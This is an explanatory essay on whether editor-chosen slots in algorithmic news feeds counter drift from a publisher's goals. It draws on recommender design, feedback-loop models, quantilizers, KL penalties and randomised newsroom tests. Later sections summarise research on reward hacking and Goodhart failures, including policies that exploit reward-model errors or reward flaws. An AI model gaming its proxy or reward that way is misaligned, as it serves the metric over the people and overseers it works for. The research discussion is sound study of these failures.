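# Human-chosen slots in recommendation feeds as a guard against drift

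## What human-chosen slots are and what drift means

A human-chosen slot is a position on a web page or in an app's feed that a person fills, while an algorithm fills most of the positions around it. News sites, public broadcasters and streaming services all have them. On the home page of *The Globe and Mail*, a national newspaper in Canada, for example, editors place the top three stories by hand. Sophi, a program that the paper's own data scientists built, fills every other position, and it rescores the articles and updates the pages every ten minutes. This account of the Globe's system comes from an article by a Globe product manager, published by WAN-IFRA, a trade body for news publishers.

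The editors also kept some control over the other positions. They set limits on the mix, such as at most four articles on politics and two on sport, and they can overrule Sophi, though by the paper's account they seldom need to. In an A/B test, which randomly assigns visits or users to two versions of a page, Sophi's version had a click-through rate more than 17% above that of the traditionally edited one. Hermida and Simon found, in *AI in the Newsroom*, that much of the press coverage of Sophi appears to rest on the Globe's press releases and on award announcements. They tried for several years to interview the people behind Sophi, without success.

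The Globe has a stated goal, meaning a public account of what its pages are for. The award entry in the Online News Association's *Sophi Automation* describes a "mission to build a better Canada". Sophi instead scores stories by how much they contribute to winning and keeping subscribers, to registrations and to advertising income. The goal and the scores may favor the same stories most of the time. Drift is the movement of a feed's content away from the stated goal as the system, its users or its staff adapt to data about what people click, watch and come back for. Whether three hand-picked stories can counter drift depends on how the rest of the page is chosen.

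### How a recommender works

A recommender is software that chooses which items from a large set to show a user. Companies keep the details private, but in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together the common design from company blogs, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents.

The system starts by removing items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remainder to perhaps 500 candidates. For each candidate a heavier model estimates the probability that this particular user will click on it, share it, comment on it and so on. Such measured activity is engagement. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, adds up the results and sorts the candidates by the total:

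score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(share) + …

In an invented example, the model predicts a 4% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a share for a report on the city budget, and a 10% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a share for a story about a celebrity divorce. If the company counts one share as five clicks, the budget report scores 0.09 and the divorce story scores 0.20, so the divorce story appears higher in the feed.

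A final step, called re-ranking, adjusts the order so that, for instance, five versions of one story do not fill the screen. Platforms may care about this variety because a lack of it undermines engagement over the long term, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025).

Real formulas have more terms, and many include penalties for spam or low-quality sources. X (2026) published a description of its main feed's ranking along with the code. It lists fifteen actions that the model predicts, from likes and replies to blocks and reports, and the final score is a weighted sum of these predictions. No term in the sum represents the importance of a post. However, *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that X released only part of its code.

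Then the system logs what the user did. Few people rate what they read, so the system learns from traces such as purchases, searches and time spent on an item (*Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, 2026). Engineers retrain the prediction model on these logs, and the new model ranks the next round of items. The logs are biased because nobody can click on a story that the page did not show, and people click more on stories at the top. The Globe's data scientists try to subtract this "promotion bias" before they compare articles.

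### Why engagement is only a proxy

A proxy is a quantity that a system can measure and optimise in place of its real goal. Clicks are a reasonable proxy for interest, and a recommender that ignored them would serve a lot of irrelevant news, but they leave out a lot. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural data mostly capture fast, emotional reactions, so a model trained on them learns what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection. Return visits are also an imperfect proxy. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), a paper on chat assistants, uses a return within six hours as its label and acknowledges that this does not distinguish users who came back because the assistant helped from those who came back because it hadn't.

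The best direct measurement here is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), which compared the engagement ranking on Twitter (now X) with a reverse-chronological feed and asked users about the posts in each. The engagement ranking amplified angry posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking selected. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility but may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with, so a better proxy can still have a problem of its own.

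For a newsroom, even a perfect measure of what readers prefer would not measure whether they are well informed. Keeping them well informed is closer to what a public broadcaster's remit (its legal or contractual duties) requires. Sophi's score goes beyond page views to consider subscriptions, which probably makes it a better proxy than raw clicks for a paper that depends on subscribers, but it still measures value to the business.

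### Four routes of drift

The simplest route to drift requires no change in anyone. The algorithm ranks items by the proxy, so it promotes even those that score well for reasons unrelated to the goal. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. *PROXIMA* (2026), a paper on choosing metrics for online experiments, gives the textbook case of clickbait that raises the click rate while satisfaction falls. The Twitter audit is evidence of a gap between the proxy and the goal on a live platform.

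Retraining can also cause drift, because the system's recommendations affect the data it later learns from. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated this feedback loop with shopping records from Amazon and listening records from Last.fm, a music service. Their simulated users took some choices from the recommender and made the rest on their own, and the recommender retrained at regular intervals. In every model they tested, the range of things each user consumed narrowed over time. How often users followed the recommender affected how wide that range was at the start, but not whether it narrowed.

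A field experiment suggests that a live recommendation system can be sensitive to small changes. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a Chinese short-video platform that tried to get its users to go to bed. For one week in 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., it gave a small scoring boost to clips of celebrities telling viewers to sleep. Each user in the treated group got at most one boosted clip, in a feed of roughly 400 videos a day. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, and it was still 3.6% above the control group's eight weeks after the boost ended. Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the feed rose by 3.9% relative to its previous level, while the share of civic news fell by 0.9% and that of current affairs by 1.3%.

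These percentages are changes in small shares of the feed (civic news fell from 4.85% to about 4.80%), and the researchers inferred the retraining from the pattern of effects rather than observing it. But the pattern is hard to explain otherwise, because the effects outlasted the clips and the categories that gained most were those that fans of celebrity videos already tended to receive. This suggests that a human-chosen slot is hard to seal off from the rest of a feed, since an item that people at the company chose to promote became training data like any other.

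Users may change too. If a feed shows little but crime, some readers may come to want crime, and an accurate model of their interests will then serve more of it. Starting over with a new algorithm would not undo this kind of drift. There is less evidence for it in these systems. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a mathematical study of opinion drift, cites findings that people tend to follow even random recommendations, but following a recommendation is very different from acquiring a taste. In a *SimUSER* (2025) experiment that used language models in place of people, fifty simulated film fans saw only action and horror films and came to rate those genres higher, mostly after twenty pages of scrolling.

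The last route to drift is through the staff. Before Sophi took over the Globe's pages, the home page editors were already doing its job by hand, using its scores, which appeared as red and blue circles beside the stories. Owens, in *Why The Globe and Mail trusts an AI to run its paywall*, quotes an account of how they spent all day moving the red ones down and the blue ones up, until the editor-in-chief asked the data scientists what would happen if the computer made some of those decisions. Reporters can adapt too, and *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) recommends regular monitoring to stop journalists from gaming the metrics for short-term gains. On open platforms, outside producers have the same incentive, and *CHASE* (2026) studies what happens to a whole population of content when its makers keep rewriting it to suit a ranker.

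### Where human judgement can enter

A fixed slot is one of several ways to add human judgement to an automated page. The New York Times uses all of the methods below on its home page, according to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024).

- Editorial pool: editors approve a set of items, and the algorithm selects or orders only within it.
- Human-chosen slot: an editor fills a given position, as in the "Top News" section that many news products put above a personalised "For You" section.
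- Editorial weight: editors score a story's importance, and the score enters the ranking formula beside predicted engagement.
- Exposure minimum: every item gets a guaranteed number of impressions (showings to a user) before the algorithm may demote it.
- Final override: an editor pins, moves or removes an item after the algorithm has done its ranking.

Forms of human selection differ in how much they leave to the algorithm. An editor-approved pool keeps out stories that editors reject, but it doesn't determine which approved story appears at the top. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a research newsletter that works this way, with the Associated Press supplying the stories and an algorithm personalising the selection.

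Weights affect every position on the page and take several forms. Columbia Journalism Review described a system in which staff give each finished story a news value from 1 to 5 and a short, medium or long lifetime, and an algorithm then places the stories. Swedish Radio's journalists label stories that serve its public service goals, while the Dutch public broadcaster NPO bases its weight on the judgement of its audience rather than its editors. It polls thousands of audience members a day about the public value of what they watched and feeds the answers into its recommender, as *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) reports.

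A weight is also easy to weaken without anyone noticing, whereas the removal of a slot is visible on the page. Suppose editors rate the invented budget story 5 and the divorce 1. If each point adds 0.05 to the score, the budget story ranks first, by 0.34 to 0.25. If each point adds 0.02, the divorce ranks first, by 0.22 to 0.19. The editors' ratings are the same, and only someone who can see the formula would know why the page looks different.

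### Share of positions and share of attention

The human share of a page can be measured by positions or by clicks. Three human-chosen slots on a page of fifty stories are 6% of the positions, but readers usually start at the top, and if those slots were there and drew 30 of every 100 clicks, the human share of clicks would be 30%. At the bottom of the page, the same slots might get almost no clicks. According to the Globe's award entry, the algorithm curates 99% of its content, and Hermida and Simon report that Sophi is used on 99% of the paper's digital properties. Neither figure measures the human share of the home page.

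Layout affects how often people see human-chosen items. In an app that fills the screen with one video at a time, every item gets at least a glance, so positions and impressions nearly coincide. On a news site, many readers arrive through a social media link and never see the home page, where the hand-picked stories appear. A figure for the human share therefore means little unless we know whether it counts positions, impressions or clicks.

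### Protection and survival

The case for human-chosen slots rests on two claims that need separate evidence. The weaker claim is that a slot holds a worthwhile story when an editor puts one there, which is true but not very interesting. The stronger claim is that the slot also keeps the other forty-seven positions near the feed's stated goal.

There is some reason to doubt that human-chosen slots guard against drift, because a slot leaves the scoring formula unchanged and so does nothing directly about the gap between proxy and goal. Slots could still act on the other routes to drift. Responses to hand-picked stories might give the model data about subjects it had stopped showing, readers might keep a taste for those subjects, and editors who still choose by judgement might stay in practice. But if readers scroll past the hand-picked stories, the model can learn that those subjects don't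 interest them. In the sleep experiment, the system apparently learned that people wanted more entertainment.

Comparing feeds with and without the slot, preferably with users assigned at random, would test whether it protects against drift. It would be evidence of protection if the positions the algorithm fills stayed closer to the goal in feeds with the slot. It would be evidence against protection if those positions looked the same in both groups, or if the algorithm showed less of what the slot already supplied. Such a test has to run for months. In simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, heavier use of recommendations could seem to benefit individual variety in a snapshot taken at the end, but following the same users over time showed variety falling. If one model learns from both groups, the slot will also affect the group without it, so the measured difference will probably be too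 small.

The other claim is that the slot survives, meaning that it keeps its size, position and independence over the years. It is under pressure because a test can measure how many clicks are lost to the slot, while no comparable number measures what it does for an informed public. Dated records of a page can show whether size and position have changed. Survival is more likely if the slots remain stable and near the top, especially through a redesign or a bad year for revenue, and less likely if they become fewer or move down the page.

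Independence is harder to observe. An editor who fills the top three positions by following the engagement scores is no longer making an independent choice. One can check how often the editors' picks match what the algorithm would have put there. A match that grows over time is a bad sign, but not proof. Editors and algorithms will agree on the day of an election or an earthquake, and an algorithm that trains on past front pages may have moved towards the editors' choices. A better test is whether the editors still run an important story at the top when its engagement score is poor.

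## Mathematical models of a reserved human share

Testing a slot's effect on real readers takes months. Modellers can instead write down rules for how interest forms and simulate a reader's scrolling for any length of time. The results depend heavily on those rules, but the models show fairly clearly what content from outside the feedback loop can do and how much of it a page would need.

### When exposure feeds interest

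*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models one user and a set of items, which can be single stories or whole subjects such as sport. The user's interest in each item is a number, high if they like it and negative if they dislike it. At every step the system shows a few items. A click slightly raises the user's interest in that item, and a pass lowers it. Higher interest makes the next click more likely. Items do not affect one another.

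In this model, interest is degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. In the weak form it may keep coming back, while in the strong form it moves away permanently. The weak form requires only that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above some threshold and some chance of falling when it is below it. The strong form also requires that steps are limited in size and that, far from the middle, interest moves outwards on average by an amount that does not shrink towards zero. The click rule meets all these conditions, so interest in any item that the system keeps showing forever ends in obsession or aversion, and the recommender affects only how soon this happens.

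In the simulation, five recommenders each chose five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. Four of them soon narrowed the feed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. The fifth showed items at random, and interests still drifted, but much more slowly. Adding a little noise to an accurate recommender sped up the drift because it helped the system find the items with the strongest effect on interests, while larger amounts of noise slowed it.

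Random selection is the purest source of content from outside the loop, since it does not depend on what the user clicked. An editor's choice does not depend on clicks either, so in this model an editor's slot should slow drift without stopping it. A pool of new items can stop drift if it grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item has to keep coming back. The system must also use the new items. In simulation, the two recommenders that already had access to the user's responses continued to degenerate however fast the pool grew.

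News supplies endless new items only if each story counts as an item. If each subject counts as one instead, a reader who sees politics at the top of the page every morning sees the same item for years. Under the click rule, each politics story the reader skips then makes the next one less welcome, so a slot could put readers off the subject it was meant to protect.

Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, made the user in the same model less predictable, first by adding random noise with an average of zero to the user's interests. Interest still grew without limit, both in their proof and under all four selection methods they simulated, although the noise slowed the growth. The proof assumes that the system has settled on a fixed set of items, but the simulations gave the same result when it hadn't.

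In the next version of the model, the user has a chance at each step of losing interest and starting afresh. This limits how far the feedback loop can raise expected interest, even with a fixed pool of items. If resets are complete, the limit is about the average step size multiplied by the average number of steps between resets. With an average step of 0.005 and a reset about every hundred steps, expected interest stays below about 0.5.

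Khritankov and Pilkevich have in mind resets such as the user satisfying a curiosity, a new concern arising in the user's life or the item disappearing. An election might also cause a reset. A hand-picked story would count as one only if it made the reader drop an old interest. Most stories probably only add some variety, so they are more like the noise.

### Better data and bored readers

In both of these models, the user's tastes change. Outside content has a different effect if tastes stay fixed and only the algorithm's estimate of them goes wrong. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) contrasts two toy film recommenders. One trains on responses to its own recommendations, wrongly estimates that two users have the same preferences and gives them increasingly similar films. The other recommends at random and avoids this error. Editors do not pick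 at random, but they show everyone the same story regardless of past clicks, so the responses can help correct the model's estimates of each user's preferences. The case for a human-chosen slot is stronger as a source of data than as a way to preserve taste.

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that never recommends harmful items, although users can find them elsewhere. At each step, the user either accepts a recommendation or rejects it and chooses from everything that exists. The platform maximises the probability of a click minus λ times the probability of harm, where λ is the weight it gives to harm.

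If preferences never change, the best policy for every value of λ is to show the items with the highest scores, so the harm term has no effect. This is because users can be harmed only by leaving, and they are least likely to leave the most clickable page. A company could therefore add a harm penalty to its objective in good faith and get the same feed as before.

Chee and colleagues then let each choice pull the user's profile towards the chosen item, while a weight β pulls it back towards an inherent profile that recommendations cannot alter. The page most likely to be clicked today may therefore not be the safest in the long run. They prove that the obvious method, which alternates between finding the best policy for the current user and working out how that policy changes the user, can end arbitrarily far from the best long-run policy. Periodic retraining follows a similar cycle, though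 the proof doesn't cover real systems.

They tested a method that anticipates changes in users, using film ratings and counting films with a "Severe" parental rating as harmful. For action films, the simulated probability of harm was 5.5%, against 7.1% for a policy that treated users as fixed, and clicks were higher. Recommending films uniformly at random did worst, with a 16.2% probability of harm, because bored users went elsewhere. On a news site, worthy stories that readers don't want could also drive them elsewhere.

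The anchor in this model, β, is a property of the reader. Raising β narrowed the differences between policies, since no policy could then move people very far. A reader with firm interests, or with a newspaper subscription and talkative friends, needs less protection from the feed.

The requirement can also apply to what people choose. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, study a recommender that offers short menus to a user whose tastes depend on past choices, and that must keep the chosen items varied. Some mixes of choices can't be produced by any sequence of menus. But if every item has at least a small chance of being chosen, the recommender can approximately achieve any sufficiently varied mix, whatever the user chose before. The variety requirement can even help the recommender, by stopping it from leading the user into rabbit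 holes that are hard to reverse. This is an argument for requiring that human-chosen items get a share of clicks, which reserving positions for them would not guarantee.

### A worked example

None of these papers models a fixed human share directly, but a few lines of algebra can show its effect. The example and its numbers are invented.

A reader's interest in public affairs is x, between 0 and 1, and everything else on the page is entertainment. The algorithm exaggerates the reader's leaning. In its part of the page, the share of public affairs is

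g(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

so a reader at 0.4 gets about 0.31. A share s of the reader's exposure is human-chosen and always half public affairs. Interest moves towards exposure and comes to rest where the two are equal:

x = 0.5s + (1 − s)g(x)

Perfect balance, x = 0.5, always satisfies this equation, but it may not last. The slope of g at 0.5 is 2, so the algorithm doubles any small departure from balance, and the reserved share then multiplies the result by 1 − s. With s = 0.2, a reader who slips from 0.50 to 0.49 gets a page with a public affairs share of 0.484, so the gap has grown from 0.010 to 0.016, and it will keep growing. Departures shrink over time only if 2(1 − s) is less than 1, so s must exceed 0.5. Jiang and colleagues use the same kind of slope test for their simplest model.

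To find where the reader ends up instead, write y for x − 0.5. Then g(x) − 0.5 equals 2y/(1 + 4y²), and the resting condition becomes

y = (1 − s) × 2y / (1 + 4y²)

Either y is 0, which is balance, or 1 + 4y² = 2(1 − s), which gives

x = ½(1 ± √(1 − 2s))

A reader who starts at 0.4 goes to the lower of these two points.

| Human share of exposure (s) | Where interest settles (x) | Public affairs in the algorithm's part |
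|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 13% |
| 0.45 | 0.34 | 21% |
| above 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

At s = 0.2, the human-chosen slot supplies 0.10 of the final 0.11. The slot guarantees the reader a minimum exposure to politics, but the algorithm fills its four-fifths of the page almost entirely with entertainment. A reader who starts at 0.6 drifts towards politics and settles at 0.89, and the slot then provides some relief from it.

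The values in the table apply when human-chosen items get as much attention as the rest. If each draws half as much, human-chosen items in a fifth of the positions supply 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.11, of the reader's exposure, and interest settles near 0.06. A publisher could report an unchanged human share of positions while the floor fell by almost half.

The reserved share needed to restore balance depends mostly on how strongly the algorithm exaggerates the reader's interest. If the exponent in g were 1.25, the slope at 0.5 would be 1.25 and any share above 0.2 would restore balance. If the algorithm mirrored the reader's interest, with g(x) = x, any reserved share would eventually do so. With an exponent of 3, more than two-thirds of the page would have to be reserved. Outsiders rarely get to measure how strongly a ranking system exaggerates.

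The reader in the example also has no interests except those the page creates. A fifth of the pull on interest could instead come from the reader's own lasting, balanced taste, like the inherent profile in Chee and colleagues' model. This would have the same effect as raising the human share s from 0.2 to 0.36, and interest would settle at about 0.24.

The result also depends on what editors put in the slot. If they fill it entirely with public affairs, the first term in the equation becomes s, and at s = 0.2 the reader who started at 0.4 climbs to 1. The slot pushes the reader past the middle, and the algorithm then moves the reader the rest of the way. If these items draw only half the attention, the same reader sinks to 0.13. A small slot can have a large effect when a reader is near a tipping point, but the algorithm's exaggeration creates that tipping point, and neither outcome is balanced.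 It takes experiments to find out whether real reading diets narrow like this.

### The harm a slot leaves possible

A reserved share gives a very weak guarantee about the rest of the page. If the average harm from a human-chosen item is h and the worst available item does harm H, then the average harm per position can be as high as

s × h + (1 − s) × H

Suppose a pool of 100 stories includes one fabrication that would do 1,000 units of harm, and the other 99 do none. Editors who can't recognize fabrications and pick at random would do an average of 10 units of harm per position. The fabrication also has the highest predicted engagement, so an algorithm that always shows the top story would do 1,000 units per position. Reserving a fifth of the exposure for the editors would reduce the average to 802. With perfect editors, it would fall to 800. The guarantee improves only in proportion to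 the reserved share, s, however good the human choices are.

The optimiser can also compensate for the slot. Suppose engagement peaks when public affairs makes up 15% of the whole page, and an optimiser working on the page as a whole has settled on that share. Editors then take over a fifth of the page and fill half of that space with public affairs, which supplies 10 percentage points. The optimiser cuts public affairs in its own part from 15% to about 6%, so the total stays at 15%. This can happen without anyone intending it. Re-ranking for variety would have the same effect if it counted the editors' picks. The slot changes the total only when it supplies more public affairs than the optimiser would have shown anyway.

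*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to goals that a proxy objective leaves out. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the system's proxy covers only some of them. If the optimisation converges, every missing attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly to increase one in the proxy.

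One of their examples is a content recommender whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1.

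A reserved share that guarantees 3 units of diversity raises the total to 16.5, so the guarantee is worth having. But the system provides only those 3 units and puts everything else into its two targets, with about 6.7 of each. Well-being, which has no slot, is still zero.

The losses can be far worse if attributes can fall without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily badly off, provided that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Omitting one attribute is sufficient if its minimum is low enough. By that reasoning, a slot for civic news does not protect people from a feed that makes them miserable in some other way.

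The model assumes that the proxy ignores some attributes entirely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's objection that proxies that respond to everything people value, but more crudely, are equally worth studying. They find that these can fail too. In a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, a proxy that misjudges a single state can be catastrophic, because a strong enough optimiser will choose that state. This shows that a bad proxy can pass a strict test, but not that this is likely. A feed also displays many items at once, so one misjudged story can't take over all of it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more familiar failure. If a proxy gives even a small reward for reaching an intermediate step, a system can earn more by staying there than by going on to the goal. Return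 visits could be such a step for a newspaper that wants informed readers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The system can hold constant every attribute missing from the proxy while it improves the others, which is safe but requires someone to know what is missing. Or people can keep revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time, which works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to the revisions. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. On a news page, revising the proxy would mean changing the weights in the ranking formula.

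### Quantilizers

An algorithm can keep its own choices close to human ones at every position, without reserving any positions for people. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed one such method, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

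MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, so picking from the top tenth causes at most ten times as much expected harm as imitation. The bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to measure, because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Quantilization gets the highest expected score of any strategy with the same guarantee.

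In the example with the fabricated story, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the ten most engaging stories. The fabrication is one of them, so the average harm is 100 units, compared with 802 under the reserved fifth. A slot guarantees that the stories editors would choose keep at least a fraction s of their usual probability. The harm arises because the slot does not cap the probability of anything else.

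An editorial pool with some random selection near the top would be a rough quantilizer, but the pool has to reflect what editors would run. If they approve thousands of stories without much thought, the base distribution already has a high expected loss, and the quantilizer's bound is a multiple of that loss. *When to use quantilization* argues that the approach is useful only when hidden losses, which may be large, are rare in the base distribution and some fairly common actions score well above average. If there are no such actions, imitation is better. If hidden gains could be as large as hidden losses, any quantilizer short of full imitation loses its guarantee, because it may miss gains that had balanced the losses.

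Repetition is the weakness that matters most for a feed. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. With q = 0.1, each choice can become ten times as likely as before, so a particular pair of choices can become a hundred times as likely and a particular run of fifty 10⁵⁰ times. This compounding does not matter if each story does its damage separately, but drift is a property of the whole run. It is ordinary for an editor to choose one crime story, but not to fill a page with fifty. Quantilizing whole pages would restore the bound, but would require describing the distribution of pages that editors might produce.

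### Penalties for leaving the human baseline

Companies that train chat assistants commonly use a softer kind of anchor. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Since the reward model makes mistakes, the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the original model:

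average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The KL divergence measures how much more likely the new model's answers have become, averaged over those answers on a logarithmic scale, and β is the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. An answer that scores two points more than another gains a factor of about 7 in relative probability when β = 1, and about 55 when β = 0.5. In a feed, the baseline would be the mix of stories that editors normally run, and the penalty would pull every position toward that mix.

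The KL penalty limits an average, so a very large change in the probability of a very rare event may add little to it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can defeat the penalty when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. Some policies then achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model and no more real value than that model. They do this by occasionally producing an answer that the reward model vastly overrates.

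Suppose that one in a thousand of a policy's answers has a reward above 10,000, which adds at least 10 to the average reward. If the reward is heavy-tailed and the original model gives such answers with probability one in 100 million, the policy's KL divergence from the original model is about 0.01. If the reward is light-tailed and the probability is e^−10,000, the divergence is about 10, a thousand times as large for the same gain.

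Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty works when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and that real value can then grow without limit as β falls. They also tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A deliberate search for overrated text found none extreme enough to defeat the penalty. However, they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why this kind of training works as well as it does.

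Engagement, as a proxy for value, may have heavier-tailed errors than these reward models, because a few posts spread enormously and their popularity may have little to do with their value. A feed could then stay close to its editors' usual mix on average and still promote one disastrous post to everyone.

A different measure of distance fixes this particular problem. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) cites a proof by Huang and colleagues that a penalty based on chi-squared divergence gives guarantees that KL penalties cannot. Chi-squared divergence grows with the square of the change in probability, so rare, extreme changes incur a large penalty. In the heavy-tailed example above, the penalty rises from about 0.01 to about 100.

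No measure of distance can distinguish a good departure from a bad one, though. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested in four simple grid games whether any penalty weight would rank a truly better policy above both a safe policy that had stopped learning and one that exploited a flaw in the reward. With one method of choosing actions, such a weight existed in every run of one game and in no run of the other three, with both KL and chi-squared penalties. With another method, such a weight existed in at most six out of ten runs in any game. In the remaining runs, a penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the improvement, or the exploit ranked first.

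The baseline can also move. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) examines training in which the current model periodically replaces the original as the reference point. In theory, five such rounds should have the same result as one round with a fifth of the penalty. In the experiments, true reward was significantly higher than in a single round, which the paper attributes to the path that training takes. A publisher that redefined "what our editors normally run" each year, using pages the algorithm had helped to fill, would weaken its constraint in the same way, with no particular reason to expect the same improvement.

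## Randomised tests of editors against algorithms

Few experiments on real readers have compared editors with an algorithm. Most published tests of news recommenders compare one algorithm with another, often a list of popular stories. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* reviews two decades of these tests. On Forbes.com, for example, the best of 20 methods had a click rate 37% above that of a popularity list, and an early Google News system beat such a list by 38%. These results don't measure the effect of letting an algorithm fill a position that an editor used to fill.

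Two tests on live news pages come closer, and they seem to contradict each other on whether personalisation narrows reading.

### One slot on a German home page

From December 2017 to May 2018, a large German news site let an algorithm fill one position on its home page. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) does not name the site but reports that it had more than 20 million visitors a month, had no paywall and earned most of its income from advertising.

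The home page listed about 80 articles in a single column, and editors chose both the articles and their order. Each time someone opened the page, software randomly showed one of two versions. One version kept the editors' order. In the other, the first three articles stayed where the editors had put them, but the algorithm could move any article from further down into slot 4, typically raising it ten places. Slot 4 drew about 3% of the site's clicks, so the change was small, and the site did not tell readers about it.

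The algorithm follows a method that Google engineers developed for Google News. It scores categories of news, of which there were several hundred, and then picks an article from the category with the highest predicted click rate. Leaving aside how often a reader clicks in general, the prediction for a category is

current share of all clicks × (n × r + G) / (n + G)

Here n is the number of past clicks by this reader, and r is how strongly the reader favours the category compared with everyone else, so r = 2 means twice the usual share. The constant G acts like a number of imaginary past clicks at the average rate. If sport currently draws 20% of all clicks and G is 10, the prediction for sport is 20% for a new reader. For a reader who favours sport twice as much as others, it is 30% after 10 clicks and 38% after 90. The slot therefore starts with whatever is currently popular and comes to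 depend on the reader's own history.

Across all 155 million visits, the algorithm's version of slot 4 got 1.1% fewer clicks per visit than the editors'. The overall average was about 0.028 clicks per visit. But when Claussen and colleagues compared each reader's visits under the algorithm with the same reader's visits under the editors, the algorithm's version got about 4% more clicks.

The 4% gain applies only to returning readers, because a within-reader comparison needs at least two visits from the same person. It leaves out about 17 million visits, presumably from people the site saw only once, for whom the algorithm had no history. The 1.1% loss is closer to the result the site would have got in that slot by using the algorithm for everybody.

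For readers with up to three earlier visits, the editors' choice got more clicks. The algorithm overtook the editors at around five visits. For readers with 50 visits its lead was 18.5%, and further history made little difference. The site recognised readers by their cookies, so it treated a loyal reader who deleted them as new. Among people whose reading was close to the average, the algorithm matched the editors even without personal data. It did badly with newcomers whose tastes were unusual, but learned more from their later visits.

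The choice for slot 4 also affected clicks on the rest of the page. For readers with no history, the algorithm's choice drew an estimated 0.008 fewer clicks per visit in slot 4 than the editors' choice, and another 0.066 fewer across all the other positions, which together averaged 0.73 clicks per visit. For regular readers, the algorithm's choice increased clicks elsewhere. The reason for the large effect on newcomers is unclear, but they may stop scrolling when they see an irrelevant story near the top, and so miss the editors' choices further down.

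A programming error created a second experiment. From 1 to 6 January 2018, the algorithm used personal data only from 2017 because that year was hard-coded. Its data became more outdated each day, and clicks on slot 4 fell to 11% below the editors' level. The loss was smaller for readers with long histories. In this setting, an algorithm seems to need a constant supply of fresh clicks to outperform an editor.

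Editors also did better when the news was unusual. On the roughly one-fifth of days when at least one subject drew exceptional interest, the algorithm's slot got about 3% fewer clicks than the editors'. When German athletes won gold medals at the 2018 Winter Olympics, the editors' version got more clicks on sports stories in slot 4. But on days of big news about the coalition talks and a resignation, the algorithm still got more clicks on political stories, though its lead was smaller than usual.

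In January and February 2018, returning readers clicked on more political stories in slot 4 when an algorithm designed only to maximise clicks filled it. This result runs against the usual worry about engagement ranking. The site concentrates on politics, finance and sport, so many regular readers may come for the politics.

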